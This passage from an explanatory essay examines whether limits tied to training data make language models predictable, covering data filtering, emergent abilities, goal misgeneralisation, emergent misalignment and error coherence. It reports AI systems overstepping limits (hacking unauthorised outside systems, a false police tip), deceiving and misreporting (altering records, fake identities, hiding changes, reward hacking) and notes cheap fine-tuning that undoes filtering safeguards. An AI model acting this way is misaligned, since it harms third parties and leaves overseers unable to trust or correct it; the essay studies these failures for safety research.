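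The two sources can also reinforce each other. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that misbehaviour can spread from reward hacking to other situations. The paper reports that ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chats but not on agent tasks. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers trained the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and being bad.

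Marks and colleagues' picture of characters explains this quite well. In human writing, people who cheat on tests are more likely than others to lie about other things. Rewarding a model for cheating therefore makes its character more like a cheat's in other ways too. Marks and colleagues cite a similar case in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express a desire to harm people. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, so that writing it was merely helpful, the model did not turn hostile. In the reward hacking case, a model may find a trick by trial and error that no human has described, but its idea of what sort of person would use that trick comes from human writing.

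## Predicting or removing dangerous abilities by inspecting the training data

Premise 3 is that people can know in advance what lies within the limit and can control it. On this premise, if a model can only apply and recombine procedures from its training data, a developer could read the data, list what those procedures make possible, and delete whatever would be dangerous. The developer could also delete data without making the list, for example by removing every document about viruses even if it didn't know what a model would have done with them.

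Nobody can list the dangerous abilities a model will learn by reading its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern collections contain at least hundreds of millions of documents. It is also hard to tell from a document what a model will learn from it. Ruis and colleagues had to score 5 million documents to find out which ones had helped their models with slope questions, and some turned out to be computer code that calculated a slope. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that some text improves an ability without containing any knowledge of the subject. So forecasters mostly study models instead of data, and try to predict what a larger model will be able to do from smaller ones.

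### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict emergent abilities, which only larger models have. Nolfi lists arithmetic and step-by-step reasoning among their examples. Models below a certain size made no progress on these, and above that size progress began abruptly.

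In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps were a "mirage" caused by the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a test of sums with five-digit answers gives credit only when all five digits are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. The score starts near zero and then leaps, even though accuracy on single digits improves fairly steadily.

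Better scoring doesn't remove every sudden jump in ability. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. A larger network can learn internal circuits that a smaller one has no room for. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous scoring smooths some jumps but others persist. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point can end up in two separate groups.

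Even if Schaeffer's explanation covered every case, forecasters would still have to know in advance which smooth quantity to measure. The harm may also depend on the all-or-nothing score, since four correct digits of a five-digit code don't open a safe.

Marosi and Antal (2026) made progress on a narrower question in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They removed some or all of the training signal for particular skills and measured how much later each skill appeared. In chess, where the skill was responding to check, measurements on models with up to 431 million weights predicted the delay in models with 1.3 and 3 billion. For ordinary web text, measurements on models with up to 1 billion weights predicted the delays of six skills in models with 7 billion.

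But each prediction starts from the learning curve of a large model that had all the data. A developer can use it to estimate how far a missing lesson will set a skill back, but not to predict when a skill that nobody has measured will appear. Marosi and Antal also chose the skills beforehand, which a developer worried about unexpected skills can't do.

### Twenty steps in a row

An ability can also appear suddenly when a model learns nothing new and only becomes more reliable. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and gets each one right with probability p, its chance of finishing the task is p²⁰.

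| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Chance if the model notices every failure and can retry once |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 97% | 54% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 97% would more than quadruple the chance of completing the task, but someone who tested only single steps might call the improvement modest. A model under the composition limit, which can chain learned procedures but can't invent one, could improve this much without learning any new procedures.

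The results of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network look similar. On average, Mythos Preview completed only six more steps than Claude Opus 4.6, but it was the first model to finish all 32.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently. If mistakes cluster, so that one attempt in ten fails at every step and the rest succeed at every step, 90% reliability per step gives a 90% chance of finishing. Tests of single steps can't distinguish this from the 12% case, because the average is 90% in both.

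Recovery from errors changes the result just as much. An agent that runs a command and reads the error message can often try again. As the table shows, a 90% reliable model with one retry per step does as well as a 99% reliable model with none. If the 90% reliable model notices only half of its mistakes, its chance of finishing is about 32%. Recovery also depends on the task, because someone can easily rerun a failed program but can't undo setting off an alarm or ruining a laboratory sample.

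So a forecaster needs to know how reliably the model performs each step, whether its failures cluster, how often it notices them and which ones it can undo. The training data doesn't contain this information.

### What evaluators would have to test

If the retrieval limit held and a model could only reproduce or blend close matches to its training data, testing would be fairly easy. Evaluators could take dangerous tasks described in the data, change the details and check that the model failed. They would only need to test single skills.

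Under the composition limit, all of those tests could come out as expected without measuring the danger, which would lie in chains of skills. Evaluators can't test every chain, since even 1,000 skills make about 41 billion sets of four. Instead, they have to start from the harm, work out which sequences a real attacker would need, and test those at full length. Testing shorter chains is a poor substitute unless evaluators also know how errors accumulate.

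Under the human-ability limit, a model can't gain kinds of ability that its human writers lacked, but it could still find a method that nobody has listed. To test for this, evaluators would have to give the model a goal and a way to check its attempts, then let it search. The result would depend on how long they let it run. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 5,000 will almost certainly succeed.

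Evidence from mathematics and computer security already shows that the best systems are not limited to procedures from their training data, so a safety case based on single-skill tests would be inadequate for them. Open-ended searches cost far more, and evaluators usually have less money and time than the people they are worried about.

### Forecasting from parts and from trends

One way to forecast a risk is to break a harmful project into stages, estimate the chance of getting through each one and multiply the estimates. Small errors multiply too. If five stages are each given a 50% chance, the overall chance is 3%, but if the real figure for each is 70%, it is 17%. The method also covers only the route the forecaster thought of. Mythos Preview, for instance, sometimes broke in through a different software flaw from the one researchers had assigned.

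Estimating the stages is difficult even with good measurements. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on three stages of misuse in chemistry and biology:

- how much the model knows
- how well it keeps refusing when someone presses it over several turns
- how usable its answer is if it gives in

Scores on the three stages were only weakly to moderately correlated (0.33 to 0.56), and models with similar knowledge differed a lot in how well they refused. Across 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every company's family of models, refusal improved in only some families, and the severity of the answers hardly changed. The trend in any one stage would therefore have been misleading about the others.

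FUSE measures existing models and doesn't forecast future ones. It also leaves out long autonomous work and all work in the physical world, where uplift trials have found the largest gap between models' knowledge and what novices can do. Jin and colleagues use an AI judge only to rank models, not to estimate absolute risk, because it scored models 18 to 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale.

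The other common method is to extend a trend, which works better for a model's overall prediction error than for particular abilities. Mythos Preview arrived about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line for computer attacks. That is a fairly small error for a forecast about a fast-moving technology, but it leaves defenders who planned around the trend with less time to prepare.

OpenAI made a better forecast in biology. In June 2025 it expected some successors of o3 to reach the High threshold in its safety policy. O'Brien and colleagues record that by August it had decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as having reached that threshold. This is a weak test, because the same company made the forecast and judged whether it had come true.

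Guesses about breakthroughs did much worse, including Tao's suggestion of 2050 for further progress on the Riemann hypothesis and Chollet's expectation that GPT-5 would disappoint. These few cases are not a systematic record of forecasting accuracy, and people tend to remember spectacular misses. But if they are representative, forecasters can predict roughly when a measured ability will reach a given level, and are much worse at foreseeing an ability that nobody has tracked.

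### Deleting a subject

Developers who can't predict what a model will do with dangerous text can still remove the text. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They targeted knowledge related to biological weapons and tested for it with harmless stand-in questions written by biologists.

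A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. The researchers then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter deleted every flagged document, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a second program to keep harmless flagged documents in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

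Multiple-choice questions were a poor test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore also scored each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on these questions and showed no apparent loss of general ability.

The result held up well against retraining. Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, and safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, and the models still resisted much better than the alternatives. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but it restored nothing in the filtered models because they had no hidden knowledge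 to recover.

But filtering didn't stop a model from using information that someone gave it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. An additional technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, did stop models from using the supplied information. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

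We would expect this if the composition limit were true. A model that can chain procedures needs only the missing link, which can come from training or from the prompt. So even if premise 1 is true, a developer could fail to control the system unless it can also keep the missing text away from users. O'Brien and colleagues answer that anyone who can find the text for the model could have read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is a fair answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing if the user needs help understanding the text, or if an agent is searching thousands of papers for the one that matters.

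### How long the ignorance lasts

Filtering works better on larger models by at least one measure. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Removing individual medical words and phrases left the largest model only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents left it as good as one trained with about 1/30. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one generated the statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria" in reply to a user.

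The gap grows because unfiltered models keep improving at the subject while filtered ones mostly don't. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same in specialised biology models after removing viral proteins from the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation between their predictions about mutations in viral proteins and laboratory results rose by 0.20 in unfiltered models but by only 0.07 in filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both.

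However, fine-tuning the largest filtered model on the missing proteins restored its ability to the level of the unfiltered model for less than $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

Both estimates assume the attacker already has suitable data. For proteins this is realistic, because most sequences are public. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle for weapons knowledge. The data and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, even though they were only a harmless stand-in.

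Researchers disagree about whether restoring an ability gets easier as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training. Marosi and Antal also found that restoring a missing skill took less retraining as models improved. In chess and web text, the amount fell about tenfold with each step on their measure of progress. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with size, because their larger models learned faster but had more to catch up on. They had trained every size on the same amount of data, which may explain part of the difference. If restoring an ability does get easier, a filter that is adequate for today's models will protect less in later ones, even though those models appear to lack the ability more completely before anyone retrains them.

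In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the effect of filtering last longer. They filtered out medical documents, and after every 50 steps of ordinary training they took one step that deliberately made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. With filtering alone, a model with about 1 billion weights needed 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. With the extra steps, it needed 2.1 million tokens. This is a large improvement, but still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

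The novel-length figure seems to conflict with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the tests were different. Matching an unfiltered model's average error on medical papers is easier than answering specific factual questions, and the models also differed in size and subject.

Filtering also takes an ability away from everyone, including people who develop vaccines or defend networks. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose keeping dangerous subjects in removable parts of the network. Their 800-million-weight model had separate small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. During training, documents on a subject always updated its module but only sometimes updated the rest of the network. With a module switched off,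 the model behaved much like one that had never seen the subject, and this held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. One training run gave them five versions of the model, where filtering would have needed five runs. But they tested retraining with only about half a million tokens per subject, and a determined attacker could use far more.

### Working out what was removed

Filtering may also fail to remove an ability because models can learn from small amounts of relevant text. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English web pages, some of which quoted a little French, and the model still learned basic French. Removing words and phrases instead of whole documents is partly a response to this problem.

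A harder problem is that a model may work out the missing knowledge from text that doesn't state it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place they called City 50337, such as the roughly 16,900 km between it and Sydney. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, so no single distance narrowed down the location much. Afterwards the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning.

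In other tests, models learned whether a coin was biased from separate records of single flips, and stated a function's definition after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests the ability grows with scale, but both were unreliable when the hidden structure was complicated.

The Paris example is less alarming than it looks, because the model had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to infer that a new name referred to it. If a developer deleted a dangerous method from the training data, the model would have to reconstruct the method itself from its effects. The function tests come closer to this, but the functions were very simple, such as dividing by three and rounding down.

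Later work has extended these findings to other kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that read that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, and then answered in German when researchers addressed it as Pangolin. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns models that use facts from earlier training to explain later examples. But *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models need a lot of training data before they can combine two facts, such as who A's father is and who taught him, without writing out the steps. A model that writes out its steps has less difficulty. So a developer who tests whether a model has silently absorbed a withheld fact should also test whether the model can derive it with time to think.

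Marosi and Antal tested how well chess models could respond to check after training only on games in which nobody was ever in check. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the human's move above the other legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on games that included checks. So the models could choose well among legal replies to check without having seen any in training.

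They mostly lacked the rule that a player must respond to check. In a related experiment, a model that had read such positions but never trained on the replies gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. When the researchers then trained it on the replies, less than 1% of the data that a new model would need shifted a third of its probability away from those moves. A made-up rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn, so the model had a head start specifically on the real skill.

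Other missing pieces are impossible to guess. In one standard notation for molecules, a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes, a convention that nothing else in the data implies. A model that had never trained on these digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. After two training steps with the digits restored, the probability was 0.36. A model that understands the rest of the notation can learn this convention almost at once.

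Maiwald and colleagues found that a protein model inferred little about missing viral families from the ones it was trained on. When they removed only some families from the training data, the model got worse at those and stayed about the same at the others. They see this as encouraging for proposals to restrict access to data on the most dangerous viruses.

Training a model only on text from before a certain date may be the most thorough filter. *Introducing talkie* describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained only on text from before 1931. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of later events. The descriptions became less probable after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the trend levelled off. Predicting history is much harder than inferring a fact from hints, so this result doesn't rule out that a model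 could reinvent something a filter had removed. But a date cutoff is a useful way to study the question, because we know exactly what the model can't have read.

### Facts, skills and habits

These results fit the training-data limit best for arbitrary facts. A model can't deduce from general knowledge which mutation turned up in a particular experiment or which digit closes a ring, so it usually doesn't know such a fact if it never saw it in training. Sceptics who call language models predictable and developers who hope to make a model safe by deleting documents are closest to being right about facts of this kind.

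Removing training data about a skill delays a model's learning of it more than it prevents it. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-weight model after removing 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust. When they asked it to write short Rust functions, 18% of its attempts compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After further training on the full data, equal to 13% of the original training, the figures were 37% for the filtered model and 41% for the unfiltered one. Writing Rust mostly takes general programming skill, which the model had learned from other languages.

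The same reasoning applies to hacking, so filtering the training data is unlikely to remove that ability. Anthropic's researchers attributed Mythos Preview's skill at attacks to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Even if a developer deleted every paper on computer security, as Roland and colleagues in effect did with their module, the model would probably still learn to find flaws by reading programs closely. To prevent that, the developer would have to delete programming from the training data too, and programming is a large part of what customers pay for.

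Filtering also works poorly against bad habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not tendencies that don't depend on such knowledge, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Deception is probably one of these tendencies. Nobody could filter every lie out of human writing, and a trick that a model discovers through reinforcement learning isn't in any document.

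## What a limited model does in situations unlike its training

A developer can filter a model's training data but can't foresee every situation in which people will use the model. Some people find a limited model reassuring here too, for the following reason:

1. A model that only applies learned procedures will fail in situations that differ in kind from its training.
2. A failing model can't carry out a harmful plan.
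3. So a limited model is least dangerous in the situations nobody has tested.

Step 1 has some support. For example, LeCun told Manyika that on questions outside the training set "you get nonsense". But the argument depends on failure being all or nothing. Training gives a model abilities, such as finding its way around a computer network. It also teaches safe behaviour, which means pursuing the aim its operators intended, staying within their limits, and stopping when it can't do both. In an unfamiliar situation, either can carry over without the other.

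| | Safe behaviour carries over | Safe behaviour fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ability carries over | The model does the job as intended | The model competently does something its operators didn't want |
| Ability fails | The model gets stuck, then stops or asks for help | The model blunders and keeps going |

The reassuring argument considers only the bottom-left cell. Jin and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge of chemistry and biology differed a lot in how well they refused dangerous requests, which suggests that ability and safe behaviour vary separately.

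### When safe behaviour carries over

The theorem-proving systems of 2026 belong in the top-left cell. They found proofs that did not appear in any document, and they did what mathematicians asked, at least where a checker could confirm it.

The closest example of the bottom-left cell comes from Vaid's experiments on cheating, in which a faulty test made a programming task impossible to complete honestly. Agents had instructions to stop and explain in that situation. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate get away with cheating, while most agents running on one OpenAI model cheated. So a model has to learn to stop when it can't do a task, and some models learn this better than others.

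### When both fail

If a model makes a mistake and keeps going, the harm depends on what people have put it in charge of. They usually decide that from its record, which consists mostly of familiar cases. Suppose one case in a thousand is unfamiliar, and an agent handles 99.9% of familiar cases correctly but only 20% of unfamiliar ones. Its overall success rate is 99.8%, compared with 99.9% if it handled unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. Its operators would hardly notice the difference until a mistake in an unfamiliar case caused serious harm.

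A limited model may be more likely to cause an accident than an obviously bad one, because nobody gives an obviously bad one any responsibility. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by the software engineer Boris Tane to make AI agents the first responders when a company's software breaks. The agent would fix what it could and call a person only for a problem that is "genuinely novel". It would therefore have to recognise novel problems, which is hard for a system that applies whichever learned procedure seems closest. Hochstein compares this to automating a control system with what may be the most complex software people have ever built.

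In one documented accident, on 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder through a police website. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out, and that the tip didn't seem to have diverted police resources. The company told the police on 7 October and planned to publish an account of the incident, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

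The tip was useless to detectives, and the model should not have sent it, so the model seems to have failed in both ability and safe behaviour. But the first news reports didn't explain why the model sent it. The model may have been competently carrying out a task it had misunderstood, which would put the case in the top-right cell.

Such accidents are probably common. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products that protect companies from this kind of damage, so it has an interest in a high count.

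### Running past the coin

A model can also keep its abilities in a new situation while pursuing the wrong aim, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin.

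The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned the simpler goal.

Langosco and colleagues define the failure precisely. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Its goal misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new setting and its behaviour τ there satisfies, on average,

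p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would behave this way, averaged over the goals it might have. The right side is the probability that a device that wasn't optimising anything would behave this way. So the definition covers an agent that fails while appearing to pursue a goal, but not one that just falls into a pit. The researchers computed the two probabilities directly only in a much simpler grid world.

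The agent only ran and jumped as it had in training, so its behaviour is consistent with every version of the training-data limit. Inspecting the training levels wouldn't have shown which of the two aims it would learn, because every level fitted both. Premise 3, that people can know in advance what a limited model will do and can control it, fails here even though the whole system was a small game.

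The remedy was more varied training. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned the right goal by continuing to train on levels with moved coins, without reward information. In each case, though, the researchers already knew which two aims they needed to separate. Langosco and colleagues point out that complex tasks have many goals that coincide with the intended one in training but diverge from it later.

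Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions. They used reinforcement learning to train models on versions where the correct answer was always option A, and rewarded only correct answers. They tested the models on new questions with the options shuffled. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled options got 67% right.

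Some models still worked out the correct answer but chose A anyway. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, an AI judge found this in about 66% of answers, while a simpler automatic check of the final number in the reasoning found it in 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but by either measure the model had kept some of its mathematical ability and had stopped using it to choose answers.

The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the 1.5-billion-weight model picked A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after ordinary training. Given a choice between a harmful course of action and honest work, it chose the harmful one in 84% of attempts when that was option A and never when it was option B. Further training on shuffled questions didn't fully remove the habit, and two of the three copies still picked A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

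These models are small and the task is artificial. The Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights mostly resisted, but size alone doesn't explain why, since a Llama model with 8 billion weights fell from 82% to 31%.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports a similar failure on real computers. Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the supposedly sealed environment connected to the internet. In a sealed environment, models that solved the exercise also attacked only permitted targets, just as agents that reached the right-hand wall in CoinRun's training levels also reached the coin. Once the environment was connected to the internet, the models could still hack but no longer kept to permitted targets.

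Anthropic found that this was more than a mistake about where the model was. When the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic called the actions misaligned but narrow. The models did nothing beyond trying to solve their exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop the task.

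### Safety training is learned too

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests and to ask permission much as it learns to solve equations, from examples and rewards. Any limit on how far it can go beyond its training therefore also applies to its safe behaviour. A model under the retrieval limit would behave safely only in situations that closely resemble its safety training.

A tight limit would affect how a model applies safety rules as well as how it uses dangerous abilities. People who believe in such a limit sometimes apply it only to the abilities they fear. They expect a model to be unable to adapt a known attack to a new target, but able to apply a rule about attacks to that target. If anything, one might expect the reverse, because pre-training covers an enormous range of skills, while safety training uses a much smaller set of examples. Pre-training therefore probably covers many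 situations that safety training doesn't.

Safe behaviour could still carry over to new situations further than ability does. Some safe behaviour is simple, and "stop and ask" fits almost any situation, whereas an attack has to fit its target in detail. Models also learn good conduct from ordinary text, which contains many examples of people behaving decently, as well as from safety training. But whether safe behaviour carries over further depends on what a particular model has learned, and the limit itself gives no reason to expect it.

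Newer training has greatly improved Claude's results on the blackmail tests, but a later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes new scenarios in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them. So developers can close the gaps in training that they find, but success on the old tests doesn't show how many remain.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

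Research that began in 2025, with the insecure-code case that Marks and colleagues cite, found that training a model to do one bad thing can affect much of its other behavior. This would be unexpected if models learned only narrow procedures. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It said AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband consider a contract killing.

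Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show the effect. Even the affected models usually refused openly harmful requests, so they hadn't simply lost their safety training.

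Nothing in the coding examples mentioned enslaving anyone. The model could have learned how villains talk from ordinary text, and the new training made it more likely to talk that way. This doesn't refute the composition limit, under which a model can combine learned procedures but can't invent one. The result is a bigger problem for premise 3. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict the outcome. The paper's explanation is that becoming generally bad is a more stable and efficient solution for the model than being bad at one thing.

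Later work makes the effect look less mysterious. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 questions from real chatbot conversations and measured how far each lay from the bad training examples, using the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning:

distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

Here a is the list of numbers that represents the question inside the model, c is the average of those lists over the training examples, and cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction. The further a question was from the training examples, the less malicious the answer after fine-tuning. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. This figure is slightly inflated because it uses the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, but the correlation held across many layers. Rewriting the same training content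 in a different format, such as turning advice into code, roughly halved the effect.

So bad behaviour spreads well beyond the training data but weakens as situations become less like it, as one would expect if models are limited to some degree. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly. This gives premise 3 some support. But to make such a prediction, a developer would have to suspect the data, and would need to measure the model as well as read the data.

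If good behaviour fades in the same way, safety training protects best in situations that look like its examples. Li and colleagues didn't test that, and such results can easily mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to cure a misaligned model, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar.

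### Random errors and consistent ones

The emergent misalignment and CoinRun results concern errors that point in a particular direction. A limited model might instead just lose the thread. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of error is more common as models improve and tasks get harder. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

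Suppose the correct setting for a machine is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance is 100 and its error is therefore also 100. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error, which is 0 for the consistent model and 1 for the erratic one. Goal misgeneralisation would show up as bias, since the CoinRun agent runs to the right almost every time.

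The researchers gave each question at least 30 times to several reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors were. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as incoherent or slightly more so. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They still worry about AI pursuing badly chosen goals that developers did train for.

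If this is right, it supports part of the reassuring argument, because a model that loses track of what it is doing over a long task would struggle to plot against its operators for months. But the evidence doesn't establish that much. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that incoherence measures only the proportion of error that is random. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would be 99.9% incoherent and almost never wrong. Members of the research team replied that "coherence" was a confusing term and that they had overstated some implications, and they revised their summary.

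*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that models are more erratic when they reason for longer. Harder questions take longer, so the Anthropic researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the long ones were still more erratic. But a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can, so the pattern could come from the questions and not from the models.

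An incoherent system can also be powerful. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes a proposal by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. By this formula, a system with a capability of 1,000 that applies 5% of it coherently is more effective than one with a capability of 40 that applies all of it coherently.

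Random errors are also the easiest kind to overcome by trying again. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. They note that this is often impractical in the real world, where actions can't be undone. But an attacker testing exploits on a private copy of a program can fail repeatedly with almost no consequences, so incoherence offers little protection.

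### When accidents are an engineering problem

Sceptics can reply that incoherent failure is an engineering problem, not a route to catastrophe. Engineers build safe systems from unreliable parts by adding backups, limiting what each part can do and investigating failures. LeCun makes a version of this argument when he compares AI with the jet engine.

The reply is strongest when errors are random. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each makes a mistake in 1% of its decisions. If the mistakes are independent, about ten copies go wrong in each round of decisions, and a second agent that independently misses 1% of mistakes would reduce that to about one every ten rounds. But if the same 1% error rate comes from one situation that the model always misreads, all 1,000 copies fail together whenever it arises, which can cause one very large accident instead of many small ones.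 A second copy of the same model would probably miss the mistake too.

Some failures also involve concealment, which random error doesn't explain well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overstepping and deception. The list includes only deliberate behaviour, so it can't show how common such cases are among all failures. But engineers can't treat such an agent like a faulty machine part, because it may falsify the records they would use to find the fault. KRDO reports that in an institute's hacking tests, an agent created several fake identities to get malicious code approved for a public software project, and altered earlier records after someone challenged it.

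Engineering measures also help only if someone implements them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that before the July incidents it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added others, such as monitoring that can intervene in real time. These are ordinary engineering measures, which supports the sceptics, but Anthropic doesn't believe the incidents were purely operational problems.

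Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and the industry learned from them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current AI rules don't reliably lead to this kind of learning. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.
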